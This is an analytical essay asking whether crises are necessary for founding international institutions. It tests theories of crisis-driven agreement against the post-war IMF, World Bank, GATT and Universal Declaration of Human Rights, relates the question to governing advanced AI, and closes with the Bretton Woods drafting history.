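# Crises and the founding of international institutions: the post-war cases and advanced AI

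## The claim and the four post-war cases

Between 1944 and 1948, governments agreed on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Second World War was still being fought or had recently ended, and people remembered the Great Depression. Many scholars and officials have drawn the general lesson that crises and catastrophes allow states to build international institutions they could not build before. This lesson has recently come up again in the debate over how to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

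The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (October 2026) that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". In his account, the League of Nations required the First World War and the United Nations the Second. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, came out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to their use in the trenches. Chesterman then qualifies this claim by noting that states moved fast on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, but still find action on climate change difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement. AI looks worse to him than climate change because it moves quickly and there is neither consensus nor much will to coordinate.

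Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, takes the opposite view of what governments should do. In May, Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, called for "governance built before the catastrophe, not as a response to it". She argues that a company or state that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, so everyone understands the risk but nobody has a reason to reduce it alone. She wants a broad coalition with shared norms, expert review and penalties, on the model of the FATF, which did not have to wait decades for states to ratify a treaty. In September, Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposed that the two countries agree now on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of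 AI research that AI systems do on their own, and on which development steps would slow or pause when those signs appear.

Chesterman describes how institutions have come about, while Wagman argues for how this one should. Both can be right unless a crisis is strictly necessary, in which case her programme cannot succeed. Her precedents do not settle whether it is. She cites nuclear proliferation, terrorist financing and financial collapse as shared risks that states have united against, but the FATF took on terrorist financing in October 2001, the month after the 11 September attacks. The FATF had existed since 1989, however, so the crisis expanded the remit of a body that governments had already built.

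### Three versions of the claim

People who agree with the general lesson often mean something weaker than "requires." The claim has at least three versions, and different evidence would refute each.

In the necessity version, states never build a major lasting institution without a crisis first. One counterexample would refute it. The Montreal Protocol is an obvious candidate, though much depends on whether its negotiators thought they were in a crisis. A defender could also argue that a treaty on one family of chemicals is not "major". Research on how states agree on common rules gives a more general reason for doubt. Levy, Young and Zürn (1994) surveyed this research in *The Study of International Regimes* and found several routes to agreement, such as a dominant state supplying the rules or states of nearly equal power negotiating them. They concluded that the search for necessary conditions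 was "likely to prove frustrating and relatively fruitless".

Some writers limit the necessity version to speed. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, suggests only that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. A former chief of staff at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies, makes the related point in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that governments can act quickly when crises erupt, as they did in creating the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Only an institution built quickly without a crisis would refute this narrower claim.

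The sufficiency version holds that a crisis is enough to produce an institution. A single crisis that produced no institution refutes it, and probably nobody would defend it explicitly. But anyone who puts off building an institution until a disaster happens, expecting agreement to follow, is relying on something close to it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

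In the probability version, a crisis raises the chance that states will agree on a lasting institution, compared with similar problems where no crisis occurred. No single case can refute this; that would take evidence that states found institutions about as often without crises as with them. Some crises can hinder agreement without contradicting the claim. The outbreak of the First World War, which Chesterman credits with the League of Nations, also halted talks in 1914 on rules for Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago, for six years. Levy and colleagues note that the arrangement of 1920 was radically different from the proposals of 1914.

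All three versions of the claim need a time limit. The IAEA began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. If twelve years later still counts as "after a crisis", almost every twentieth-century institution was founded after one, and the necessity version becomes impossible to refute.

### The terms

A crisis here means a sudden and widely recognised failure or harm that decision-makers believe calls for an urgent response. A slow harm that officials feel free to put off, as they mostly have with climate change, is not a crisis in this sense, however large it is.

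A focusing event is a rare, visible and harmful event, such as the failure of a large bank, that draws public and official attention to a problem. The bank's failure becomes a crisis if finance ministers believe they must act within days. A window of opportunity is a limited period in which states can agree on a change that was blocked before. A crisis may open a window, but so may an election or a new invention, and governments can let a window close without using it.

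"Critical juncture" is the most technical of these terms. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, lists "crisis" among its common synonyms, but the two differ. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define critical junctures as relatively short periods with a "substantially heightened probability" that what people decide will shape the result under study. Choices matter more than they did before or will afterwards, because the usual economic, ideological and organisational constraints have loosened, and what people choose then constrains what they can do later. Two consequences of this definition matter for the post-war cases:

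- Change is not part of it. If leaders seriously considered a new arrangement, could have had it, and went back to the old one, the period was still a critical juncture.
- A period can be critical for one institution and not for another, even when the two are closely connected. It is therefore not enough to call 1945 a turning point. One has to say for what.

An international institution is a lasting set of rules agreed between states, with or without an organisation to run it. Political scientists often call the rules on a single subject a "regime". Levy and colleagues define regimes as agreed principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes that govern how actors deal with one another in a specific area. They distinguish regimes from organisations, which have a material existence. The two are easily confused because organisations often do a regime's monitoring and paperwork.

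### The four cases

The distinction between rules and organisations divides the post-war cases, which are legally quite unlike one another.

| | What it is | What it does | Agreed | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | An organisation that a treaty created | Lends to member states that run short of foreign currency; monitors exchange rates and economic policy | July 1944, at Bretton Woods in the United States | December 1945; open for business in March 1947 |
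| World Bank | An organisation that a treaty created | Lends for development, and at first also for post-war reconstruction | July 1944, at Bretton Woods | December 1945; open for business in June 1946 |
| GATT | A treaty that states applied provisionally | Bound its members to lower tariffs and to rules against discrimination in trade | October 1947, in Geneva | January 1948, provisionally; the World Trade Organization took over its rules in 1995 |
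| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | A resolution of the UN General Assembly, not legally binding | Lists the rights that belong to every person | December 1948, in Paris | On adoption, since a resolution needs no ratification |

"Post-war" is a loose label for the first two, since the delegates at Bretton Woods finished their work before the war ended.

Agreement also required very different commitments from governments. To join the IMF and the World Bank, a state had to ratify a treaty and pay in capital. To join the GATT, it had to cut tariffs that some of its own industries wanted to keep. The Declaration needed only a vote in the General Assembly. The case that the war made agreement possible may well be stronger for some of the four than for others.

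The four institutions also came out of one post-war settlement with one leading state, so they are closer to one observation than to four independent ones. Levy and colleagues describe the United States of the 1940s as clearly the dominant economy and as the country that took the lead in building the GATT. In the same period, governments also drew up a charter for an International Trade Organization, but the organization never came into existence.

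### What counts as lasting

The claim is trivially true if every communiqué that follows a disaster counts as an institution. "Lasting" therefore needs tests, and three reasonable ones are whether the institution survives, whether states use it, and whether it changes what they do.

Survival is the easiest to check, but it can mislead. The IMF still exists, yet the fixed exchange rates that its founders meant it to oversee broke down in the early 1970s. Survival is most informative when the conditions that produced an institution have gone, a point Levy and colleagues make with the GATT. American economic dominance declined from the 1970s as Japan and Europe caught up, and the world economy went through crises in the late 1970s and early 1990s. Members adapted the GATT's rules and sometimes acted against them, but there was no round of competitive devaluations and no wholesale return to protectionism.

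Their explanation, taken from the political scientist Robert Keohane, is that working rules make behaviour more predictable, make further deals easier to reach, produce information that would otherwise be hard or impossible to get, and give states reason to expect to meet again. Keeping an institution may therefore be easier than founding one. That would help the crisis claim, since a crisis would only have to get states past the difficulty of founding.

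Levy and colleagues distinguish rules that states use from rules that exist only on paper. They sort regimes by how formal the rules are and how far the parties' expectations converge around them. A regime with written rules but no such convergence is a "dead letter". If expectations do converge, and states regularly refer to the written rules and mostly follow them, the regime is "classic", and the GATT is one of their examples of this type. They look for three signs that behaviour fits the rules: clear violations are exceptional, states harmed by a violation cite the rules in protest, and violators who respond do not deny that the rules exist.

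A government that keeps its tariffs low, as a treaty requires, may have wanted low tariffs anyway. Showing that an institution changed behaviour therefore requires an estimate of what states would have done without it, and few historical cases offer a clean one. This is the hardest of the three tests, and the most open to dispute for the Declaration, which has no power to compel anyone.

Capoccia and Kelemen's rough standard is that a critical juncture must be short relative to the process it starts. A decade of upheaval may help to explain an outcome a century later, but not one the following year. The post-war settlement easily meets this standard, since governments made it between 1941 and 1949 and parts of it are now about eighty years old.

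### Selection on the outcome

People who argue for the claim usually start with famous institutions and look back for the crisis behind each one. They therefore study only the crises that produced institutions and infer that crises produce them, which is selection on the outcome. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that researchers who ignore history's "near misses" bring this bias into their comparisons. They point to Capoccia's work on European democracies between the wars, which covers both crises that democracy survived and crises that destroyed it, and so can show which decisions determined whether it survived. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, similarly asks why states agree on some cross-border problems and fail to agree on others that look similar.

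A table of four cells makes the error visible. Each cell needs its own kind of evidence.

| | Lasting institution | No lasting institution |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | A: founding histories and negotiating records, as for the four post-war cases | B: failed conferences, rejected drafts and unratified treaties that followed wars, crashes or epidemics |
| No crisis | C: registers of treaties and organisations by founding date, checked against a list of crises | D: lists of problems on which states could have acted and did not |

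The necessity version implies that C is empty, and the sufficiency version implies that B is empty. The probability version is true if A/(A+B) is larger than C/(C+D), which cases from A alone cannot establish, however many there are.

Suppose, for example, that states face 100 problems, of which 40 involve a crisis and 60 do not. Eight of the 40 lead to a lasting institution, as do 12 of the 60. The rate is 20 per cent in both groups, so crises make no difference. A historian who collected only the eight dramatic foundings would still find a crisis before every one of them.

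Cell D is the hardest to fill, because problems that nobody acted on leave few records and the size of the cell depends on what the researcher counts as a problem. Statistical studies can partly avoid this difficulty by counting years instead of problems, and comparing how many organisations states founded in years with and without a crisis. Laboratory games avoid it altogether, since the experimenter decides which groups face a disaster and can fill all four cells, but the players are not governments.

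Even a full table would not show that the crisis itself caused the institutions to be founded. The Second World War left the United States far stronger than any possible partner, and that alone might explain much of what followed. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend reconstructing each decision to establish who made it, what other options were open, and what would probably have happened if they had chosen differently. For the post-war cases, this means finding out what governments had proposed or refused before the war, and what changed their minds.

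## Theories of how a crisis makes agreement possible

A government that refused a proposal before a war and accepted it afterwards may have changed its mind for different reasons. Its ministers may never have considered the proposal before, or waiting may have become too damaging. Power may have shifted between the government and its rivals, its old policy may have lost all credibility, or it may no longer have known which rules would suit it. Scholars have developed a theory for each of these five possibilities, and each theory predicts different evidence in the minutes, drafts and votes. Several can be true of the same crisis, but they differ on whether states find it easier or harder to agree on rules they expect to last.

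### Attention

Governments can deal with only a few matters at a time, and most international problems are not among them. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how a neglected matter gets a hearing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He described three "streams" that run largely independently of each other:

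- Problems: conditions that officials have noticed and think they should do something about.
- Policies: proposals that specialists draft, criticise and revise, often for years before any minister asks for them.
- Politics: elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

A disaster pushes one problem to the top of the political agenda. Agreement still requires a workable proposal, politicians willing to adopt it, and someone to connect both to the problem. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and observed that they often have a solution ready and look for a problem to attach it to. They have to act quickly, because the opportunity ends once officials believe they have dealt with the problem, give up on it or leave office.

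Thomas Birkland compared American responses to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). These focusing events had more effect where an organised group was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable professional community, and Congress mostly discussed relief. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 helped end a long deadlock over oil-spill legislation, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

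How far this applies to agreements between states depends on the stage they have reached. Levy and colleagues divide the founding of a regime into getting the issue onto the agenda, agreeing on provisions, and putting the agreement into practice. Attention helps with the first stage. It is much less clear that it helps states agree on provisions, because any veto player (a state, legislature or other actor whose consent is required) can stop the process. Attention may lead a state to read and accept a proposal it had never studied, but a state that has already studied and rejected the proposal has little reason to change its answer because the subject is in the news.

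If attention to the crisis made agreement possible, a draft or a prototype (an earlier, smaller arrangement that served as a model) should predate the crisis. The crisis should move it up the agenda, and states should agree within months or a few years, before interest fades. If negotiators wrote the main provisions from scratch long after press coverage had ended, attention explains little.

### A higher cost of delay

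Attention is a poor explanation for agreement when everybody has known about the problem for years. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, the economists Alesina and Drazen (1991) asked why governments keep running deficits that all parties agree must end. They argued that the parties agree on the need for higher taxes but not on who should pay them, so each holds out in the hope that another will give in. They doubted that governments simply wait until things get bad enough, because anyone can foresee the deterioration, and the countries that wait longest would have to be the most irrational.

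Game theorists call this a war of attrition. The basic model comes from biology, where two animals fight over a prize, fighting is costly to both, and the first to quit loses. In the textbook version for two states, each wants an institution on its own terms but would rather have it on the other's terms than not at all. Winning rather than conceding is worth S to each state, and each year without agreement costs each of them c, the cost of delay. Leaving interest aside, the expected delay follows in four steps:

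1. A state that holds out for one more short period, dt, pays c × dt.
2. If the other state concedes at a rate of λ a year, it will concede in that period with probability λ × dt. The expected gain from holding out is therefore λ × S × dt.
3. If that gain were larger than the cost, the first state would never concede, and if it were smaller, the state would concede at once. It is willing to do either only when λS = c, so λ = c/S. The same reasoning applies to the other state.
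4. Since each state concedes at rate c/S, agreement arrives at the combined rate of 2c/S, and the expected delay is S/(2c).

| | S | c | Expected delay | Expected cost of waiting, to each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 10 | 1 | 5 years | 5 |
| Crisis raises the cost of delay | 10 | 5 | 1 year | 5 |
| Crisis also raises the stakes | 50 | 5 | 5 years | 25 |

A crisis therefore shortens the wait only if it raises the cost of delay by a larger proportion than it raises the stakes. The third row is plausible, since a slump makes a currency agreement urgent but also makes each country care more about who has to adjust. Similarly, in Alesina and Drazen's model, the prize and the cost of waiting both grow in proportion to the government's debt, so faster growth of the debt does not by itself change their ratio.

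These delays are averages, and the spread around them is wide. In the first row, the chance that the two states still have no agreement after ten years is about 14 per cent. The game also has other equilibria in which one state concedes immediately, so delay is possible but not certain.

The last column shows that a higher annual cost of delay brings agreement forward without reducing the total cost each state expects to bear. Drazen and Grilli (1990) were more optimistic about crises in *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1993. In their model, a period of very high inflation can leave a country better off because it gives rival groups a reason to settle. Measures that cushion inflation, such as indexation, delay the reform and leave expected welfare unchanged. Cushioning has a similar effect in the textbook model, where halving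 c from 1 to 0.5 doubles the wait to ten years and leaves each state's expected total cost at 5. Emergency relief could similarly delay the creation of an institution that would have made the relief unnecessary.

#### What private information adds

In the textbook version, when the two states' costs differ, the state with the higher cost is, oddly, more likely to win. State B must concede at a rate that keeps state A indifferent between waiting and conceding, so B's rate depends on A's cost, not B's. Suppose S is 10 and a crisis raises A's cost to 5 while B's stays at 1. B then concedes at a rate of 0.5 a year and A at 0.1, so A wins five times out of six.

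Alesina and Drazen avoid this result by assuming that each side knows its own cost but only the distribution from which the other's cost comes. A side with the highest possible cost concedes at once, one with a slightly lower cost concedes slightly later, and so on. As time passes without a concession, each side learns that its rival is not one of the high-cost types. It gives up when the chance that the rival is about to concede no longer justifies another moment of waiting. Three results follow that matter for international agreements:

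- The side that delay hurts most concedes first and bears the larger share of the burden.
- Delay requires uncertainty. If everyone knew which side had the higher cost, that side would concede immediately.
- The more unequal the final split, the longer both sides hold out. With an equal split, nobody gains by waiting and agreement is immediate.

A side never concedes if delay hurts it less than the extra burden it would bear as the loser. Alesina and Drazen use this to explain why France ended its fiscal crisis during the painful inflation of the 1920s, but had not ended its crisis during the deflation of the 1930s by the time the Second World War broke out. In *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, Fidrmuc and Mayes take the model to mean that moderate crises are the ones that lead to a stalemate over who pays.

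The clearest sign of a war of attrition is that governments accept roughly what they had earlier refused. The programme Raymond Poincaré used to stabilise the French franc in 1926 was quite similar to his 1924 programme, and Israel's 1985 stabilisation included many proposals that its government had previously rejected. Another sign is memoranda that recommend waiting because the other side will have to give in first.

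Studies of national reforms disagree about whether crises help. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, found in a large sample of countries that governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, at the start of a term, or when they had a large majority. Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*, found that financial crises were associated with slower structural reform. These findings could both hold if a crisis mainly speeds up measures that bring immediate relief. That would weaken the claim that crises make it easier to agree on permanent institutions, which rarely bring immediate relief.

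### Why durable agreements are harder to reach

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon treats cooperation as two linked problems. States first bargain over which agreement to have, then have to enforce it. Earlier theorists had concentrated on enforcement, arguing that states that care about the future can sustain cooperation because each has more to lose if the other retaliates against cheating. Fearon accepts this but adds that the same concern for the future makes states bargain harder over the terms.

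In his model, a deal is a point on a scale from 0 to 1. State 1 gets z a year from deal z and state 2 gets 1 − z, and only two deals, x and y, are available, with x better for state 1. Both states discount the future at a rate of r a year. The prize for winning the bargaining is therefore (x − y)/r, the yearly difference between the two deals added up over the whole future. Without a deal, state 1 loses c₁ a year and state 2 loses c₂, and each also forgoes what even the worse deal would have given it. If neither state gives in at once, the expected delay is:

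(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

The expected delay is S divided by the two states' combined yearly costs of waiting, c₁ + c₂, or S/(2c) when both costs equal c. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, c₁ and c₂ are both 5, and r is 10 per cent, so the expected delay is one year, with a 63 per cent chance of agreement within that year. If the states are more patient and r is 2 per cent, the expected delay rises to five years. Similarly, for agreements with a fixed life, the sooner the gains from cooperation run out, the sooner states settle on average.

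Negotiations over trade and arms give this some support. In the GATT's Kennedy Round of tariff talks, the key concessions came only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Two rounds later, deadlines of this kind passed without agreement as the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon also quotes a 1955 memorandum in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return.

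Verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance, also matters, because states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. In the early 1960s, serious negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could easily detect from outside the other's territory. A crisis that makes delay more harmful but leaves verification impossible should therefore produce little more than declarations.

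If Fearon is right, states in a crisis should agree quickly on temporary measures and slowly on permanent ones. They could speed up the permanent ones by allowing exit or regular renegotiation, since either makes winning the first round less valuable. But this result assumes that only two deals are possible. When states can make any compromise offer and know each other's costs, most models predict immediate agreement. When they do not know each other's costs, only some models predict delay. Fearon's test is a rough comparison of kinds of agreement, because nobody can measure how patient a government is. Disputes over territory often last for decades, while states frequently arrange joint interventions in currency markets.

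### A changed distribution of power

In both versions of the war of attrition, the two sides wear each other down. A major war can instead leave one state so strong that the others have little to hold out for. John Ikenberry compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 in *After Victory* (2001), and argued that a war of this kind matters because it destroys the old order and redistributes power. The leading victor could dominate the others or withdraw. It may also offer them a bargain:

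1. The victor knows that its lead will shrink, and wants an order that will still suit it when it is weaker. Enforcing its wishes case by case would be expensive.
2. The weaker states fear that the victor will dominate them or abandon them, and will resist an order that leaves it free to do either.
3. The victor accepts limits on its own power, such as rules that bind it too, joint decision-making and standing commitments that are difficult to leave.
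4. In return, the weaker states consent to the order and take part in it, although the victor's interests have largely shaped it.

Ikenberry expected the bargain to go furthest where the gap in power was wide and the leading state was a democracy. He reasoned that outsiders can observe and influence a democracy's open political system, so they have more reason to believe its promises. He used this to explain why the settlement of 1945 relied on institutions more than the settlements of 1815 and 1919 did.

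Ikenberry's theory is more specific than the older theory of hegemonic stability, which holds that strong regimes are likely when one state dominates and collapse as power disperses. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, objects that the older theory covers only the supply of institutions, not why states want them. The theory also fails to explain why institutions change later than the balance of power does, or why some last longer than others in the same field. Levy and colleagues report that case studies gave the theory little support. These objections apply less to Ikenberry, who includes the weaker states' consent in his explanation and expects institutions to outlast the power that founded them.

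A victory can also end a war of attrition. It may show everyone which side loses more from delay, and in Alesina and Drazen's model that side then concedes at once. They observe that successful stabilisations often coincide with one side becoming politically dominant, as the French right did in 1926. The terms of the settlement help to distinguish this mechanism from Ikenberry's. In a war of attrition the loser accepts terms it disliked, whereas Ikenberry's bargain requires the strongest state to accept limits it would have preferred to avoid, in order to win consent. If that state wanted the limits anyway, or could ignore them whenever they went against its interests, the bargain explains little of the settlement.

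A war both horrifies people and redistributes power, and on this theory the shift in power, rather than the horror, may make new institutions possible. If so, a financial crash or an epidemic that leaves the balance of power unchanged should not lead to new institutions in this way.

### Discredited ideas and a ready replacement

A government that believes its old policy was sound will treat a disaster as bad luck. In *Rethinking the World* (2005), Jeffrey Legro asked why great powers sometimes abandon their basic ideas about dealing with other countries and sometimes keep them even after enormous shocks. He divided such a change into two steps, either of which can fail.

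The old idea first has to collapse. Legro argued that this happens when a government follows the idea and gets bad results. If the bad results come after a government has departed from the idea, people conclude that it should have stuck to it. For example, the United States broke with its tradition of keeping out of Europe's quarrels when it entered the First World War. The peace disappointed many Americans, and the tradition recovered.

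A new policy then has to take hold, and a larger shock does not help with this step. People may agree that the old policy has failed and still disagree about what should replace it. If there is one prominent alternative, a lasting change is likely, especially if the early results are good. If several alternatives compete, the government may drift back to what it did before.

Mark Blyth made a stronger claim in *Great Transformations* (2002), a study of the United States and Sweden in the 1930s and 1970s. He argued that in a deep economic crisis people no longer know what their interests are, because they no longer understand how the economy works. They turn to an economic theory to explain what went wrong, and use it to find allies, attack existing institutions and design new ones. In a war of attrition, by contrast, each side knows throughout what it wants. If Blyth is right, a new theory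 can change S itself by convincing both sides that they want much the same thing.

The attention and ideas explanations both require a proposal that already exists, so what officials believed is a better test between them than whether an old draft can be found. If only their attention has changed, officials accept the draft with the same aims as before, whereas a change in ideas leads them to give reasons they would earlier have rejected, in private papers as well as in speeches. Public statements are weak evidence because a government can adopt fashionable language to defend an old interest. The strongest evidence against the ideas explanation would be cabinet papers showing the same aims and the same beliefs about cause and effect before and after the crisis.

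### Uncertainty about one's own future position

States fight over terms partly because they can predict whom the terms will favour, and they have less to fight over when they cannot. The philosopher John Rawls took this idea to an extreme by imagining people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Real governments know their own position, so Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan proposed a weaker "veil of uncertainty" in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They argued that people choosing a general and lasting rule often cannot foresee how it will affect them, so they have reason to choose one that is acceptable from many positions.

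Young applied this to states. In what he calls institutional bargaining, states look for terms they can all accept, without knowing the full range of possible outcomes. They therefore put some effort into finding arrangements that benefit everyone, instead of only dividing known gains.

Uncertainty about which side of a rule a state will be on can shorten a war of attrition. Suppose a lending rule that favours creditors is worth 10 more than the alternative to a creditor, and 10 less to a debtor. A state that is 90 per cent sure of being a creditor prefers the rule by S = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A state that is 90 per cent sure of being a debtor prefers the alternative by the same amount. With a cost of delay of 1, the expected delay is 8/2 = 4 years. If each state is only 60 per cent sure, S falls to 2 and the expected delay to one year. At 50 per cent, neither state prefers either rule,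 so there is no delay.

A crisis helps in this way only if it makes future positions harder to predict, and it can easily do the opposite. A banking collapse, for example, may make it clear which countries are creditors and which are debtors. Young expected crises to help negotiators, but he listed them separately from uncertainty in a set of hypotheses that he and others later tested on case studies. He also noted that crises may affect existing regimes differently from new ones. In the 1980s, the population of northern fur seals fell sharply, and many American animal-rights advocates thought the treaty protecting the seals was inadequate. Observers widely believed that this was why the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol extending the treaty.

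Uncertainty makes agreement easier in Young's argument and harder in Alesina and Drazen's because it concerns different things. A state has a reason to settle if it does not know how the rules will affect it, but a reason to hold out if it does not know how much its rival loses from delay.

Young's argument also conflicts with Fearon's over rules that are meant to last. Fearon argues that favorable terms are worth more the longer they apply, which makes countries bargain harder. Young's argument implies that lasting rules are easier to agree on, because countries find it harder to tell which terms will favor them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how fast countries' positions change. A country that cedes an island has lost it for good, so durability should make bargaining over territory harder. In trade, a country that brings a complaint this year may have to answer one next year,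 so a lasting procedure for settling complaints should be easier to accept.

### Who decides that there is a crisis

All five mechanisms treat the crisis as a given. *Exogenous Shocks or Endogenous Constructions?* (2007), by Wesley Widmaier, Mark Blyth and Leonard Seabrooke, disputes this. It argues that politicians, officials and experts have to persuade one another and the public that a war or economic collapse is a crisis, that it had a particular cause and that it requires a particular response. Often the people doing this persuading are those who want a new institution.

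If this is right, the size of a shock predicts its consequences poorly. It could also bias any count of crises and institutions. If people mostly remember an event as a crisis when somebody managed to build something after it, crises will seem to produce institutions even if they have no effect. Most definitions of a crisis have this problem because they depend on what decision-makers believed. The remedy is to record what decision-makers said and did before anyone knew the outcome, and to compare it with measures that don't depend on anyone being persuaded there was a crisis, such as deaths, lost output or bank failures.

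The objection is most serious for attention and ideas, which work through interpretation. It is less serious for power, because the sinking of a navy changes the distribution of power however people interpret the event.

The term "critical juncture" carries a similar risk. A historian reasons in a circle by calling 1945 a critical juncture because the institutions founded then lasted, and then using the critical juncture to explain why they lasted. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that a critical juncture must be identified by the choices open at the time, regardless of what followed. This removes the circularity in principle, but applying the test still takes a lot of judgement because it is difficult to prove that a rejected option was feasible.

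### How to tell the mechanisms apart

A draft written before the crisis is consistent with at least two of the mechanisms, and a quick agreement is consistent with nearly all of them, so neither is enough to identify the mechanism. The table lists what each mechanism predicts and what evidence would count against it.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Disconfirming evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A proposal or prototype predates the event; it rises on the agenda straight afterwards; states agree before interest fades | Governments had already studied the proposal closely and refused it; or they wrote the main terms long after attention had moved on |
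| Higher cost of delay | States accept terms close to ones they had refused; the side that delay hurts most concedes first; temporary measures come before permanent ones | The cost of delay rose much more than the stakes and nobody moved; or the side that could best afford to wait gave way |
| Changed distribution of power | The strongest state leads, and accepts limits it would have preferred to avoid in return for consent; crises that leave power unchanged found little | States with roughly equal power founded the institution; or the limits cost the strongest state nothing |
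| Discredited ideas and a ready replacement | Officials' aims and reasons change, in private as well as in public; one replacement dominates | Private papers show the same beliefs before and after; or states agreed while several replacements were still competing |
| Uncertainty about future position | States choose general rules and say that they cannot tell whom the rules will favour; known winners and losers resist most | Governments calculated their gains and losses accurately, knew which side they would be on, and agreed as quickly as on other matters |

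## The IMF and the World Bank: what the records show

The IMF and the World Bank are a good test of these predictions because both began as dated drafts by known officials. John Maynard Keynes, then an adviser to the British Treasury, and Harry Dexter White, who directed monetary research at the US Treasury, each wrote a plan during the war. Britain and the United States had settled most of the IMF's terms before delegates from 44 governments met at Bretton Woods in July 1944.

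### From first drafts to signature

Keynes's plan grew out of a request for propaganda. In 1940 Walther Funk, a minister in the Nazi government, described a post-war financial order with Germany in charge, and in November the British Ministry of Information asked Keynes to answer it. Keynes already had some of the ideas, according to *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994), a memoir by Mikesell, an economist who joined White's staff in September 1942. The first draft of Keynes's plan circulated inside the British Treasury on 8 September 1941, according to a volume of documents from the IMF (1996).

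Henry Morgenthau, the American Treasury secretary, supposedly dreamed of an international currency in the week after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and telephoned White the next morning to ask how to create one. White's outline of a stabilisation fund and a bank is dated 30 December 1941. But a colleague, Frank Coe, later said that White had first written it that summer or early autumn, before the United States entered the war. If Coe was right, White already had the idea, and the attack led others to consider it.

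The two governments had promised each other little by then. The Atlantic Charter, which Roosevelt and Churchill issued in August 1941, named "improved labor standards, economic advancement and social security" as aims. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, describes the Charter's principles as a guide to the later negotiations, but the Charter did not commit anyone to founding an institution. Britain went further in Article VII of the Anglo-American aid agreement of 1942, pledging to give up trade discrimination in return for American war supplies. This pledge threatened the preferential tariffs within its empire, and American negotiators then used it to insist on non-discriminatory currency rules in the Fund.

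In *Proposals for an International Clearing Union*, Keynes (1942) suggested that Britain and the United States draft the charter themselves, invite the Soviet Union and perhaps a few others to join as founders, and admit everyone else later, to avoid "the delays and confused counsels of an international conference". He got much of what he wanted. The British and American treasuries argued over their plans through 1943, with Canadian officials often mediating. In April 1944 they and experts from other countries published a Joint Statement on the principles of a monetary fund, and delegates did some further drafting at Atlantic City in June. At Bretton Woods, as Mikesell recalls, the American, British and Canadian delegates quickly rejected most motions that departed from the Joint Statement. White chaired the commission on the Fund and Keynes the one on the Bank, as the Cato Institute notes.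 Delegates could still argue over the size of each country's quota, which determined its contribution and most of its votes.

The agreements then needed approval from national legislatures. In the American debate of 1945, Wall Street's international bankers and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York led the opposition. Export industries supported the agreements because they wanted stable exchange rates and fewer currency restrictions. Kahler, in *The Bretton Woods Moment*, finds the support of trade unions more surprising, as they had long objected to the harm the gold standard did to workers. Congress approved American membership that summer. Britain would accept the agreements only if the United States also provided a large loan or grant, a condition that Mikesell calls a "hidden agenda" of the earlier talks.

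The rules for entry into force show which governments could block the IMF. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) required acceptance by governments with 65 per cent of the quotas, and were open for signature until 31 December 1945. The United States had 31 per cent of the quotas, Britain 15 per cent and the Soviet Union 14 per cent. The Fund could therefore start without the Soviet Union. Without the United States, it would have needed Britain, the Soviet Union, China, France and India, because losing any one of them would have brought the total below 65 per cent. Twenty-nine governments signed on 27 December, four days before the deadline.

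The Soviet Union did not join by the deadline, although its quota was the third largest. Its delegates at Bretton Woods had found it hard to relate the arguments about exchange rates to their own economy, and had mostly spoken about the gold subscription and the duty to provide information. The Articles required members to pay part of their subscription in gold and to report their gold reserves, gold production and foreign trade. The delegates' focus suggests that the Soviet government disliked these requirements, but it does not show why the government missed the deadline.

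### Whose terms survived

Keynes proposed a Clearing Union, a bank for central banks. Countries would settle their accounts in a new currency, the "bancor", and each could overdraw up to a quota based on its pre-war trade. The Union would need no initial capital, because members could only transfer bancor to one another's accounts. Total credits would therefore always equal total debits, and the Union could never run out of bancor.

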